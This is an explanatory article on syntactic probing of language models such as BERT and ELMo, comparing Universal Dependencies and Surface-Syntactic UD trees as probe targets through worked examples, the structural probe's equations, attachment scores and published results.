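# Comparing rival syntactic analyses as probe targets for language models

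## Rival analyses of a sentence and how a probe is trained on them

Syntactic probing measures how much grammatical structure a researcher can recover from a language model's internal activations. A model such as Google's BERT represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. It learns these vectors from plain text without grammatical annotation. The researcher freezes the model, runs sentences through it, and trains a probe, which is a small supervised model, to predict a linguistic property from the resulting vectors. In syntactic probing, that property is usually the shape of the sentence's tree. If the probe predicts the trees of new sentences well, the vectors contain information about those trees.

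The trees come from treebanks, which are corpora of sentences with syntactic trees that annotators drew by hand or converted from older markup. Grammarians disagree about what those trees should look like. Each theory has its own formalism, or way of representing grammatical structure. Dependency grammar links words to one another, while constituency grammar groups them into nested phrases. Even a single formalism can have rival annotation schemes, which are the rules annotators follow to mark up a corpus. For example, dependency grammarians have long argued over whether *from* governs *room* in *from the room* or *room* governs *from*.

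When the same text has been annotated under two schemes, researchers can train one probe on each set of trees and compare the scores. A probe preference is a higher score for one analysis than for a rival on the same model and the same text. The term doesn't imply a cause, which might be the model or the annotation. Finding out which requires knowing exactly where the rival trees differ and what numbers the probe has to reproduce.

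### Heads, dependents and function words

In a dependency tree, the nodes are the words. Every word except the root attaches to one other word, its head, and is called a dependent of that head. In *the cat*, the article depends on the noun; in *chased the cat*, *cat* depends on the verb. Phrases don't need their own nodes, because a word and everything below it already form a phrase, as *cat* and its article form *the cat*. A constituency tree, by contrast, has a separate node for each phrase.

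Rival analyses of a sentence rarely differ over subjects and objects, but they often differ over function words, which are prepositions, auxiliaries, determiners and conjunctions. A head convention is a rule for which word governs the other when a function word belongs with a content word (a noun, verb, adjective or adverb). Universal Dependencies (UD) and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), two annotation schemes for dependency trees, differ mainly in their head conventions.

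| Construction | Example | Head under UD | Head under SUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary and verb | *has chased* | *chased* | *has* |
| Preposition and noun | *from the room* | *room* | *from* |
| Copula and predicate | *is happy* | *happy* | *is* |
| Subordinator and clause | *that you leave* | *leave* | *that* |
| Determiner and noun | *the room* | *room* | *room* |
| Coordinating conjunction and conjunct | *and Mary* | *Mary* | *Mary* |

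The copula is the verb *be* where it joins a subject to a predicate, and the infinitive marker *to* is grouped with the subordinators. The UD column follows the general rule that content words attach to content words, and function words attach to them as leaves, as siblings if there are several. SUD reverses the links in the first four rows and keeps those in the last two.

UD's convention makes languages easier to compare. *Function Words in Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence *The dog will chase the cat from the room* and its Finnish translation, which has only four words, one each for dog, chase, cat and room. Finnish has no articles, and it expresses "from" with a case ending on the noun, *huoneesta*. Deleting the function words from UD's English tree leaves the Finnish tree, a verb with three nouns attached directly to it. If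 *from* were the head of its phrase, the trees would no longer match, because the English verb would govern the preposition, which would govern the noun, while the Finnish verb would still govern the noun directly.

De Marneffe and colleagues follow the French linguist Lucien Tesnière in treating *from the room* as a single syntactic unit, a nucleus, that English spreads over several words. Within a nucleus there is no dependency in the strict sense, so they do not really claim that *room* is the head of the phrase. But a UD analysis has to be a tree over all the words of the sentence, so one member of the nucleus must formally serve as head, and UD uses the content word. The project's guidelines, Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, acknowledge that this is at odds with many versions of dependency grammar, and they describe some of the links as "convenient encodings of other relations without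 implications about syntactic headedness". Labels identify these links, and de Marneffe and colleagues insist that nobody should interpret the structure without the labels, but the most common probes for tree structure discard them.

SUD has a different purpose. In *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018) wanted trees closer to traditional syntax and more useful for research on word order and other matters of form. A scheme that minimizes the differences between languages is poorly suited to that research. Their main criterion is distributional, meaning that the head of a unit determines where the unit can occur. English allows *Mary slept* but not *To Mary slept*, and *The boy talked to Mary* but not *The boy talked Mary*. Since *to Mary* does not behave like *Mary*, *Mary* cannot be its head.

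The other half of that argument is weaker, because *to* never appears without a complement, so nobody can test whether it behaves like *to Mary* on its own. Gerdes and colleagues choose the preposition as head, noting that most if not all syntactic frameworks do the same. Determiners are also a problem for the criterion. *Boy* and *the boy* have different distributions, so some theories make the determiner the head, but SUD keeps the noun as head, as UD does. Neither scheme, then, follows entirely from one principle.

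Gerdes and colleagues also object that UD flattens sentences. In their example, *I am out of the office today but will be back tomorrow*, the UD tree is three links deep and one word has eight dependents, while the SUD tree is five links deep and no word has more than five. Part of this difference comes from coordination, because UD attaches every later conjunct to the first one, while SUD attaches each to the nearest conjunct.

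The two schemes nevertheless hold nearly the same information. The maintainers of SUD describe it as an alternative to UD rather than a competitor, and rules convert one into the other automatically. Gerdes and colleagues converted 122 UD treebanks to SUD and back. In the median treebank, 98.8% of words kept their original head, and 94.1% kept both head and label. The 85.0% of heads kept in a Yoruba treebank was the lowest share. These figures are slightly too high as a measure of accuracy, because a link that both conversions wrongly leave unchanged counts as a success. Even so, a probe preference for UD or SUD has to concern how the trees arrange facts about the sentence, since it can hardly mean that one scheme contains facts the other lacks.

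### One sentence, two trees

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, who trained probes on both schemes in 13 languages and mostly got higher scores for UD, illustrate the contrast with the sentence *The dog has chased the cat from the room*. Drawn with the root at the top left and each dependent indented under its head, the two trees look like this:

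```
UD                        SUD

chased                    has
├── dog                   ├── dog
│   └── The               │   └── The
├── has                   └── chased
├── cat                       ├── cat
│   └── the                   │   └── the
└── room                      └── from
    ├── from                      └── room
    └── the                           └── the
```

Two measures of tree shape are common in the literature. Tree height is the number of links on the longest path from the root to a word. Dependency length is the distance in the sentence between a word and its head, counted in words, so neighbours have length 1. The table gives the length of each link and each word's depth, which is the number of links between that word and the root.

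| Word | Head, UD | Head, SUD | Length, UD | Length, SUD | Depth, UD | Depth, SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dog | chased | has | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has | chased | (root) | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| chased | (root) | has | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the | cat | cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cat | chased | chased | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| from | room | chased | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| the | room | room | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
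| room | chased | from | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The UD tree has height 2 and the SUD tree has height 4. The lengths of the eight links add up to 15 words in UD and 12 in SUD, so the mean dependency length is 1.875 in UD and 1.5 in SUD. Most of the difference comes from *room*, which is five words after its head, the verb, in UD but only two words from its head in SUD.

The SUD tree also depends on whether *from the room* is a complement or a modifier. Kulmizev and colleagues attach *from* to *chased*. In the conversion that Gerdes and colleagues describe, the verb's complements stay on the verb but all modifiers move up to the auxiliary, so an annotator who took *from the room* for a modifier would attach *from* to *has*. The tree would then have a height of 3 and a mean dependency length of 13/8. The UD guidelines avoid the distinction between complements and modifiers on purpose because syntacticians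 cannot agree on it.

Whole treebanks differ in the same direction as the example, with taller trees and slightly shorter dependencies under SUD on average. Across 13 treebanks, Kulmizev and colleagues report an average height of 4.20 under UD and 5.91 under SUD, and an average dependency length of 3.14 under UD and 3.00 under SUD. The gap in height varies widely between languages. In the Japanese treebank, where a quarter of the words are adpositions (prepositions or postpositions), the average height is 4.40 under UD and 8.18 under SUD. In the Korean treebank, which has hardly any free-standing function words, it is 3.86 and 4.07. The difference in length is less consistent. Yan and Liu, in *Which annotation scheme is more expedient to measure syntactic difficulty*, found longer dependencies under UD in each of 20 languages, with means of 2.86 under UD and 2.52 under SUD. Kulmizev and colleagues,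 however, found that Chinese dependencies were very slightly shorter under UD, at 3.72 compared with 3.74 under SUD. This disagreement may be entirely due to the data, since Kulmizev and colleagues used a later release of the treebanks and Yan and Liu used only the test portions.

Five of the nine words (*dog*, *has*, *chased*, *from* and *room*) have different heads in the two trees. But only two of the eight links differ if one ignores which end is the head. UD links *dog* with *chased* and *chased* with *room*, while SUD links *dog* with *has* and *chased* with *from*. Both trees link *has* with *chased* and *from* with *room*, but they disagree about which word in each pair is the head, which is the main dispute between the two analyses. A score that ignores direction therefore misses most of the disagreement about heads.

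### The structural probe

Most work on rival dependency analyses uses the structural probe or a variant of it. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) noticed that a tree can be described entirely by the distances between its words, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Joining every pair of words at distance 1 recovers the tree, except for the direction of the links. The hypothesis is that a model's activations contain a subspace in which the distances between word vectors match these tree distances.

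To look for that subspace, the probe multiplies every word vector by one matrix and measures distances afterwards:

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j)^2=\big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ are the activations for the $i$-th and $j$-th words at one layer of the model, each with $m$ numbers. $B$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $m$ columns, which maps a vector of $m$ numbers to one of $k$. The symbol $\top$ marks a transpose. In words: subtract one vector from the other, apply $B$, square the entries of the result and add them up. Nothing else in the probe is adjustable. Training means finding the $B$ that minimises

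$$\min_B\ \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s^{\ell}|^{2}}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T^{\ell}}(w_i^{\ell},w_j^{\ell})-d_B(\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell},\mathbf{h}_j^{\ell})^{2}\Big|$$

where $\ell$ runs over the sentences of the training treebank, $|s^{\ell}|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$, $w_i^{\ell}$ is its $i$-th word, $T^{\ell}$ is its tree in the treebank and $d_{T^{\ell}}$ is the distance in that tree. The vertical bars around the difference mean its absolute value. Dividing by the square of the sentence length, the number of word pairs, stops long sentences from dominating.

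The annotation scheme enters the formula at one point only, $d_{T^{\ell}}$. Changing from UD to SUD leaves the model, the text, the activations and the form of the probe as they were, and replaces the target numbers. For the example sentence some of them are:

| Pair of words | Target distance, UD | Target distance, SUD |
|---|---|---|
| *has*, *chased* | 1 | 1 |
| *from*, *room* | 1 | 1 |
| *dog*, *has* | 2 | 1 |
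| *dog*, *chased* | 1 | 2 |
| *chased*, *room* | 1 | 2 |
| *dog*, *room* | 2 | 4 |
| first *The*, last *the* | 4 | 6 |

Suppose the probe puts *dog* and *room* at a squared distance of 2. The error is then 0 under UD and 2 under SUD. At a squared distance of 3, the error would be 1 under both.

Hewitt and Manning remark in a footnote that training on distances avoids "somewhat arbitrary decisions" about the heads of prepositional phrases and about auxiliaries, because the model's representation can differ from the treebank on these and still encode roughly the same overall structure. The example supports them only in part, since the choice of heads affects the target distances even though these leave out direction. Reversing a link keeps its two words at a distance of 1. But when *has* becomes the head, the subject attaches to it, and when *from* becomes the head, it comes between the verb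 and the noun. Both changes lengthen or shorten paths throughout the sentence. Only two of the eight links differ between the two schemes, but 24 of the 36 pairs of words have a different target distance. The average target rises from 2.39 to 2.83 and the largest from 4 to 6.

Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better in practice than unsquared ones, and leave the reason open. One geometrical fact does favour them. If each link of a tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and a length of one, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words is exactly the number of links between them. A nine-word sentence needs eight such directions, and the vectors of the smaller version of BERT have 768 dimensions, which is ample room for either the UD or the SUD tree. The test is hard because a single $B$ has to serve every sentence in the treebank.

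Distances give no directions, so Hewitt and Manning train a second probe, with its own matrix, on depth. Its objective, with the absolute error that they describe in their appendix, is

$$\min_B\ \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s^{\ell}|}\sum_{i}\Big|\,\lVert w_i^{\ell}\rVert-\lVert B\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}\rVert^{2}\Big|$$

Double bars around a word, as in $\lVert w_i^{\ell}\rVert$, denote its depth in the tree. Around a vector they denote its length, so $\lVert B\mathbf{h}_i^{\ell}\rVert^{2}$ is the squared length of the activation after the matrix has transformed it. The root should have length zero, and deeper words should have greater lengths. In the example, the target for *chased* is 0 under UD and 1 under SUD, the target for *has* is 1 under UD and 0 under SUD, and the target for *room* is 1 under UD and 3 under SUD. The target for *dog* is 1 under both, although its head differs. The deeper of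 two linked words is the dependent, so for the depth probe, the two analyses of *has chased* differ only in which word gets 0 and which gets 1.

Building a directed tree requires both the distance probe and the depth probe. Kulmizev and colleagues take the word with the smallest predicted depth as the root, allow links only from a shallower word to a deeper one, and use a standard algorithm to find the tree whose links have the smallest total predicted distance. An error in the depth probe can therefore reverse or rule out a link that the distance probe predicted correctly.

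Hewitt and Manning tested the method on BERT and the older model ELMo, using Penn Treebank trees in the style of Stanford Dependencies, one of the frameworks that later went into UD. On the best layer of the larger BERT, the distance probe recovered 82.5% of the undirected links. Joining each word to the next one gets 48.9%, and a probe on an untrained network with random weights gets 59.8%, so the trained model's vectors contribute a good deal beyond word order and the probe itself. The depth probe found the root of about 90% of sentences. A matrix with 64 or 128 rows did as well as a full-sized one. The experiment covered only one scheme in one language, so it doesn't show how well the probes would recover SUD trees.

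### Attachment scores

The 82.5% is an attachment score, a count of links that came out right. The literature uses three kinds.

- The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that receive the right head. The root counts as right if the prediction also makes it the root.
- The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the share of words that receive the right head and also the right label for the relation, such as subject or object.
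- The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of links in the treebank's tree that the predicted tree also contains, regardless of direction.

A probe that recovers only distances can be scored only on UUAS. UAS also requires depth, and LAS requires predicted labels, which the structural probe does not produce.

The choice of score makes a large difference when the example's UD tree is treated as a prediction and scored against the SUD tree. The UUAS is 6 out of 8 (75%), the UAS is 4 out of 9 (44%), and the LAS is 3 out of 9 (33%). The LAS is lower than the UAS only because the two schemes name a relation differently. Both trees attach *cat* to *chased* as its object, but UD labels the relation `obj` and SUD labels it `comp:obj`. A labelled score therefore means little across schemes until someone has matched the labels.

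The baseline also differs between the two analyses. Joining each word of the example to the next, with no knowledge of grammar, gets 4 of the 8 undirected links right under UD and 5 under SUD, because SUD has shorter links. A probe that scored 70% on both would therefore beat the baseline by less under SUD.

A probe that reproduced UD trees perfectly would still lose most of its UAS on this sentence if it were scored against SUD trees, so researchers score each probe against the scheme it was trained on. Kulmizev and colleagues warn that researchers who use a standard treebank can easily mistake its theoretical assumptions for scientific fact, and many probing papers do not mention that UD has such assumptions. According to *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the original paper, a good score shows that a model encodes something in a form this particular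 probe can extract, which is a narrower claim than that the model has learned it. A UD score therefore measures how well one linear map of the activations reproduces UD's distances and depths, while a SUD score measures how well another linear map reproduces those of SUD's taller trees, so the two scores are not on a common scale.

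## What a difference between probe scores can mean

If a probe recovers UD trees from a model more accurately than SUD trees of the same sentences, the UD trees may be easier for the probe to extract, for several possible reasons. For schemes that convert into each other, a short argument from information theory almost rules out the possibility that the activations contain more information about UD trees.

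### Convertible analyses carry the same information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way of estimating mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the linguistic analysis and $R$ the activations. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the analysis, in bits, before seeing the activations, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. Pimentel and colleagues apply the formula to parts of speech and to the labels of links, but it applies equally well to whole trees. Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ exactly, because that would require the true probabilities of all analyses. But a trained probe's expected cross-entropy, a measure of its error, is never below $H(T\mid R)$, so subtracting it from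 $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound.

Now let $T_{\mathrm{UD}}$ be the full UD analysis of a sentence, meaning its words with their heads, labels and parts of speech, and let $T_{\mathrm{SUD}}$ be the full SUD analysis. If fixed rules turn each into the other, anyone who knows one knows both. The uncertainty about the two is therefore equal before and after seeing the activations, so $I(T_{\mathrm{UD}};R)=I(T_{\mathrm{SUD}};R)$. If the rules lose something, the two quantities can differ, but only within limits:

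$$-H(T_{\mathrm{SUD}}\mid T_{\mathrm{UD}})\ \le\ I(T_{\mathrm{UD}};R)-I(T_{\mathrm{SUD}};R)\ \le\ H(T_{\mathrm{UD}}\mid T_{\mathrm{SUD}})$$

Each outer term is the uncertainty that remains about one analysis when the other is known. The left-hand term is zero for Kulmizev and colleagues' data because a program computed their SUD trees from UD treebanks. In these data, activations therefore cannot carry more information about the SUD analysis than about the UD analysis. They can carry more about UD only if the conversion discarded information, and Gerdes and colleagues' round-trip conversion suggests that it discards little.

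UD trees can distinguish readings of a coordinated phrase that SUD trees do not. The phrase *soup and fish and chips* can be a list of three things, or soup together with a dish called fish and chips. In UD, *chips* depends on *soup*, the first conjunct, in the list reading and on *fish* in the other. In SUD, it depends on *fish*, the nearest conjunct, in both readings. The UD tree therefore can't be recovered from the SUD tree unless an extra label marks the nesting.

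The loss is greater when the labels and parts of speech are missing, as they are from the structural probe's targets. In each of these three sentences, one word is the root and the other two depend on it:

| Sentence | Root under UD | Root under SUD |
|---|---|---|
| *Dogs have slept* | third word | second word |
| *Dogs often slept* | third word | third word |
| *Dogs chase cats* | second word | second word |

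UD gives *Dogs have slept* the same bare tree as *Dogs often slept* but a different one from *Dogs chase cats*, and SUD does the reverse. Neither bare tree determines the other, so the activations might carry different amounts of information about the two.

Even that difference would not be a fact about the model. Pimentel and colleagues start from the data-processing inequality, under which computing something from data can lose information but never add any. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about its syntax than the sentence does. If no two words in different contexts ever receive exactly the same vector, a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, then the vectors also determine the sentence. So $I(T;R)$ equals the information the sentence itself contains about its syntax. This value is the same for every model that meets the assumption,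 so any gap between bare UD and bare SUD trees comes from the language and the treebank. They conclude that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

Real probes behave differently. An untrained network with random weights would normally meet the assumption too, yet Hewitt and Manning recovered far fewer links from one than from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues found the same discrepancy when they predicted parts of speech in 11 languages from BERT and from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In principle, one can identify a word from its BERT vector and then look up its fastText vector, so fastText cannot carry more information than BERT. Yet in Turkish the probe's cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues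 attribute results like the Turkish one to limited training data, which makes some functions hard to learn.

### Ease of extraction depends on the probe

When two schemes can be converted into each other, a difference in their probe scores almost entirely reflects how easily each can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to study ease of extraction but admit that it is hard to define. The number of layers a probe needs is a poor measure, because a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if it is wide enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines ease of extraction in terms of an agent that starts with certain prior beliefs and sees a limited amount of data. This measure, Bayesian mutual information, does not obey the data-processing inequality, so re-encoding the same facts can change it. UD and SUD could therefore differ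 in a way that ordinary mutual information rules out.

An attachment score is a cruder measure, and it varies with the tool. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a conventional parser that had equally few parameters. The parser got a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe did better on another, less common metric. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaces the linear map with non-linear ones, which can yield different distances from the same activations. The preference for UD also depends on the tool. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on top of BERT and adjusted BERT along with them, the two schemes scored nearly the same. Because a preference depends on the model, the probe and the score, anyone who reports one should name all three.

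### Any tree fits one sentence exactly

Perhaps one scheme's trees simply cannot take the form that the structural probe looks for. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, prove that every tree can. Their construction gives each link $l$ of the tree its own vector $\mathbf{e}_l$, of length one and at right angles to all the others. The root sits at the origin, and every other word gets the sum of the link vectors on its path from the root:

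$$\mathbf{v}_w=\sum_{l\in P(w)}\mathbf{e}_l$$

where $P(w)$ is the set of links between the root and word $w$. Subtract one word's vector from another's, and the links that the two paths share cancel. The links that remain are exactly those on the path between the two words, so if there are $m$ of them, the squared distance is $m$. The squared length of $\mathbf{v}_w$ itself is the word's depth, so the same arrangement satisfies the depth probe as well.

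For *The dog has chased the cat from the room*, with each link named after its dependent, the five words whose heads differ get these vectors:

| Word | Vector under UD | Vector under SUD |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* | $\mathbf{e}_{dog}$ | $\mathbf{e}_{dog}$ |
| *has* | $\mathbf{e}_{has}$ | $\mathbf{0}$ |
| *chased* | $\mathbf{0}$ | $\mathbf{e}_{chased}$ |
| *from* | $\mathbf{e}_{room}+\mathbf{e}_{from}$ | $\mathbf{e}_{chased}+\mathbf{e}_{from}$ |
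| *room* | $\mathbf{e}_{room}$ | $\mathbf{e}_{chased}+\mathbf{e}_{from}+\mathbf{e}_{room}$ |

The difference between *dog* and *room* contains two link vectors under UD and four under SUD, which are the right distances.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because it worked better, but squaring is also necessary. Under UD, *chased* is linked to *dog*, *has*, *cat* and *room*, which are all at distance 2 from one another. With unsquared distances, *dog* and *cat* could be 2 apart and each 1 from *chased* only if *chased* lay halfway between them on a straight line. The same would hold for *dog* and *room*, so *cat* and *room* would have to be at the same point, 0 apart instead of 2. Coenen and colleagues show that only trees without branches avoid this problem. In the SUD tree, *chased* has three neighbours, so unsquared distances fail there too.

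A probe fitted to a single sentence is too flexible to test anything. Nine activations in a 768-dimensional space are almost always linearly independent, so for any nine target points, some matrix $B$ maps the activations to them. Such a matrix exists for the UD tree, the SUD tree and a tree drawn at random.

A whole treebank constrains the matrix far more tightly. Squared distances depend on $B$ through the symmetric matrix $B^{\top}B$, which has 295,296 free numbers for 768 dimensions. The English treebank that Kulmizev and colleagues used has 12,543 sentences. Even if these averaged only ten words, they would supply more than 560,000 distances to match, and the researchers score the probe on separate sentences. Hewitt and Manning therefore describe success as a global property of the space, meaning that a single distance measure, applied to every sentence, matches the distances in the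 trees.

A model can fit one scheme but not the other, even though their trees convert into each other. Suppose a model's activations fit UD perfectly after a linear map. In *The dog chased the cat*, the mapped vector from *chased* to *dog* must have a squared length of 1 under both schemes. In *The dog has chased the cat*, UD still requires 1, but SUD requires 2, because *has* now lies between the verb and its subject. If the vector is the same in both sentences, no further linear map can make it longer in one than in the other, so the fit to SUD fails. A perfect fit to SUD can rule out UD in the same way, if the vector from *chased* to *dog* in the shorter sentence is the same as the vector from *has* to *dog* in the longer one. Both would have length 1, but UD requires the second to have a squared length of 2. A model could satisfy both schemes only if its activations also marked, in some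 other dimension, whether the verb has an auxiliary. Probing can help to test whether they do.

The distances between words in BERT only roughly match those in a tree. Coenen and colleagues measured the links between related words in BERT-large after applying Hewitt and Manning's probe. In an exact match, every link would have a squared length of 1, but the averages ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.5 depending on the type of relation. Links between passive auxiliaries and their verbs were among the longest. In the sentences they plotted, prepositions were often closer than expected to words they relate to. Coenen and colleagues think these systematic differences suggest that BERT's representation has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks. The best-fitting tree under either scheme may therefore describe some constructions poorly.

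### Readings of a probe preference

A higher score for UD than for SUD has at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something else that a researcher can check.

| Reading | Why UD would score higher | What should also hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model organises words that way | Training on plain text put related content words close together, with function words beside them | The preference is weak or absent in an untrained network, and it persists when the rival trees have the same height |
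| The shape of the tree suits the probe | Shallow trees are easier to reproduce with distances and depths | Any scheme that flattens trees gains, however odd its grammar |
| The attachments or labels are easier to guess | Word class, position or meaning gives away more of the heads | A probe on vectors without context shows the preference too |

The shape of a scheme's trees can lower its score even when a model represents both schemes equally well. Coenen and colleagues point out that the link vectors need not be exactly perpendicular, since random vectors in a space of many dimensions nearly are. Suppose that activations followed this random version of the construction for both schemes, in 64 dimensions, about as many as Hewitt and Manning's probe needed. A dependent's vector would then have a greater squared length than its head's by 1 on average, but the difference would vary more at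 greater depths. By a rough calculation, the two words would be in the wrong order in fewer than one in a thousand links if the head is one link below the root, and in about three in a hundred if it is four links below. SUD trees have more deep links, so these errors would lower their UAS more. The correlation that Kulmizev and colleagues found between the extra height of SUD trees and the advantage of UD fits this explanation, though it doesn't rule out the others.

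Guessing is harder to assess, because UD and SUD differ more in which heads are hard to guess than in how hard guessing is overall. A simple rule for UD attaches every article and preposition to the next noun and every auxiliary to the next verb. It gets five of the nine heads in the example sentence right. A matching rule for SUD attaches articles to the next noun, a verb to the auxiliary before it and a noun to the preposition before it, and also gets five. The hard decision is where to attach *room* under UD and *from* under SUD. One scheme could still be easier to guess in a particular treebank, for instance if the language often leaves out the function word that the SUD rule relies on. For labelled scores, the number and frequency of the labels also matter.

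A probe might also use meaning, rather than grammar, to guess which content words are linked, since *chased* and *cat* go together in a way that *chased* and *from* do not. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) argues that research on syntactic probing has generally conflated syntax with semantics, and tests probes on Jabberwocky sentences, which are grammatical but made of nonsense words. This objection applies especially to UD, which deliberately links content words directly.

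Probes tend to score better on properties closer to the individual word. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 studies that use probing methods, fits a regression to 1,577 accuracy scores. It finds that accuracy is 0.18 higher for parts of speech and other lexical properties than for hierarchical structure, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The studies differ in many ways besides their targets, so the gap doesn't show why one particular scheme scores higher than another. But it is a reason to be suspicious of a higher score for a scheme whose trees follow more closely from word class.

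### Whether a model represents either tree

Some critics doubt that a better probe score could ever show which structure a model represents. Researchers probe for structures they chose beforehand, such as dependency graphs or phrase structures, and regularly conclude that the model represents them. In the talk abstract *Linguistic representations in large language models*, the philosopher Tommi Buder-Gröndahl argues that nobody has made clear what this conclusion means. According to the abstract, some readings of "linguistic representation" make the conclusion trivially true, others make it trivially false, and an informative reading is harder to find than one would expect.

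Under two definitions of "represent", comparing probe scores cannot help decide whether a model represents the UD tree or the SUD tree. If a model represents any tree that someone can compute from its activations, it represents both, and so does the written sentence. If representing a tree requires a stored graph of separate nodes and labelled links, the model represents neither, because its states are lists of numbers.

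Researchers also can't define the represented structure as the one with the highest score. In a scheme where every word depends on the word before it, joining neighbours recovers every link, so a model that encoded only word order could earn a perfect score, well above the scores for UD and SUD. That score wouldn't show that the model's grammar consists of chains. The ranking of two schemes is evidence about grammar only if both are serious analyses, which linguists have to establish by means other than probe scores.

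The best reply is to drop the word "represent" but keep the comparison. How much better a linear map can reproduce the distances in UD trees than those in SUD trees depends on how the activations are arranged, which can differ between models that carry the same information. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe, but they chose a restricted probe to test a strict hypothesis about the activation space, which a more powerful probe would not test. Pimentel and colleagues, who otherwise favour the strongest probe available, grant that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that other parts of a system can easily use. In a transformer such as BERT, the attention mechanism compares words by applying linear maps to their vectors and taking products of the results, so later layers can readily use structure that a linear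 map exposes.

A higher probe score for one analysis does not establish that the model's grammar follows it. Later layers may not use the structure available to them, and the score depends on the target trees as much as on the activations. A high score on shallow trees that any model would fit well is little evidence about BERT in particular. Control tasks, which measure how well a probe learns arbitrary labels, and description length, which measures the effort of extraction, help separate the model's contribution to the score from the probe's. Comparing trained and untrained networks also helps. If UD leads by the same margin in both, training did not produce the lead, but a lead that appears only after training at least comes from what the model learned.

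## Probing the same sentences under UD and SUD

The main direct comparison of UD and SUD as probe targets is the 2020 experiment by Kulmizev and colleagues. They trained the structural probe twice for each of 13 languages, once on a UD treebank and once on its SUD conversion, and compared the UAS on held-out sentences. The languages come from several families, use different scripts and differ widely in how much grammar they express through word endings. The treebanks, from UD version 2.4, range from 3,664 sentences for Turkish to 48,814 for Russian.

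The two models date from 2018 and 2019. Multilingual BERT is a single 12-layer network that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. ELMo is smaller and has a separate model for each language, trained on 20 million words. Kulmizev and colleagues fitted a probe to every layer of both models, and another to a learned weighted average of all the layers. ELMo's lowest layer builds each word's vector from its letters and ignores the rest of the sentence, so its results give a rough idea of how well a probe can do without context.

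### From distances and depths to a directed tree

Kulmizev and colleagues use the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, a standard parsing tool, to combine the distance and depth probes' predictions into one directed tree. They score each possible link as the negative of its predicted distance, or as negative infinity if it would run from a deeper word to a shallower one.

The algorithm has less to do here than in an ordinary parser. Its special skill is breaking loops, such as two words that each choose the other as head, and no loop can arise when every link runs from a shallower word to a deeper one. The outcome is therefore the same as if every word except the root took the nearest of the words shallower than itself:

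$$\text{head}(w_j)=\underset{i\,:\,D(w_i)<D(w_j)}{\arg\min}\;E(w_i,w_j)$$

Here $E$ is the predicted distance between two words and $D$ the predicted depth of a word.

A wrong depth can override a correct distance. In the SUD tree of *The dog has chased the cat from the room*, the target depth is 2 for *from* and 3 for *room*. Suppose the distance probe is almost exactly right, and the depth probe is right about every word except *from*, which it puts at 3.2. *From* is then deeper than *room* and cannot be its head, even though the distance probe puts the two words about one link apart. *Room* instead attaches to the verb *chased*, the nearest shallower word, two links away.

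*From* has two neighbours at distance 1, *chased* and *room*, and both now qualify as its head. One of the nine heads is wrong if the probe places *chased* slightly nearer, and two are wrong if it places *room* slightly nearer. In the second case, the probe has produced UD's analysis of the phrase despite being trained on SUD.

Under UD the same error leaves all nine heads correct. The target depth of *from* is also 2, but *from* has no dependents, and a prediction of 3.2 still places it deeper than *room*. A word without dependents can be predicted too deep by any amount without causing an error, but a word with both a head and dependents must have a predicted depth between theirs. This applies to three words under UD (*dog*, *cat* and *room*) and five under SUD (*dog*, *chased*, *cat*, *from* and *room*). A depth probe that makes errors of the same size under both schemes will therefore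 tend to lose more links under SUD, regardless of the model's activations.

### Scores by layer and language

Probes on BERT reach more than 79 UAS in some languages, while the best score on ELMo is 65, for Hindi. BERT's best single layers are 7 and 8, but the weighted average of the layers generally does better. Averaged over languages, UD scores higher than SUD from layer 3 onward in BERT and from layer 2 onward in ELMo. In BERT, the largest single-layer difference is 3 points, at layer 7, and the difference on the weighted average is 4 points. Kulmizev and colleagues found the difference on the weighted averages statistically significant at the 5% level.

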